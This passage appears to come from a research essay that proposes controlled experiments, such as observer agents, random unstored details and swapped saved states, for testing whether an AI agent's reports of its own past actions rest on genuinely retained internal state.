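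If the original agent and its control differ, the cause might be that the original processed the events, not that it acted. To test this, a third agent could read the whole session as it happened and keep the resulting state, but choose none of the actions. In a standard language model, this observer should match the original, because the model computes the same internal state from a given text, apart from rounding, whether it chose the words or someone else supplied them. Acting could leave an additional trace only in a system that treats its own outputs differently, for example by training on them alone.

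An easier control is to check whether a simple classifier can predict the agent's memory reports from its notes. Singh and colleagues used such classifiers to test models' reports on their own internal activity. They also had the models predict labels unrelated to the text's meaning, and accuracy fell almost to the level the models would have reached by always giving the most common answer.

### Details that nobody stored

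Unlike the rats that faced an unexpected question, an agent may have a record of everything, so the tester has to choose a detail at random, show it to the agent once and then remove it from every record. For example, each café's reply could have a banner in one of four colors, and nobody would tell the agent to note the color.

Over 100 such sessions, an agent that guesses will get about 25 colors right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. An agent with fixed weights and no other retained state should also get about 25. Forty correct answers would be more than three standard deviations above chance.

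The most likely explanation of a surprising success would be a leftover clue, such as an archived page or a note that calls the email "cheerful" only when the banner was yellow. The tester can check for this by giving all the remaining records to a fresh copy of the agent. If the copy also gets 40 right, the clue is in the records. If it gets only 25, the original agent has retained something that the records don't contain. Failure by the original agent is weaker evidence, because people also forget details like the color of a banner.

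### Swapping internal states

The last experiment applies only to agents that keep internal states between sessions. Suppose agent A offered a café 10 percent off, and agent C offered it free delivery. Both have the same note, "Sent the café an offer," and each has a saved state from its own session. The tester swaps the saved states and leaves the text unchanged. If A now reports offering free delivery, its report depends on the saved state.

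However, the swap might only make "free delivery" prominent in the model's processing, as mentioning it in the prompt would. The experiments with haggis and "bread" left a similar doubt. As a control, the tester could insert the saved state of an agent that only read about the free delivery. If A also says "I offered free delivery" with this state, the state carries information about the offer but not about who made it. The tester should also insert a random state of the same strength and ask unrelated questions, to check whether the swap just makes the agent less reliable.

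The tester could then have A prepare the café's next invoice. If swapping the states changes both what A says it offered and what it charges for delivery, the report and the action share a cause. If only the report changes, A describes a different offer but still charges according to the original one.
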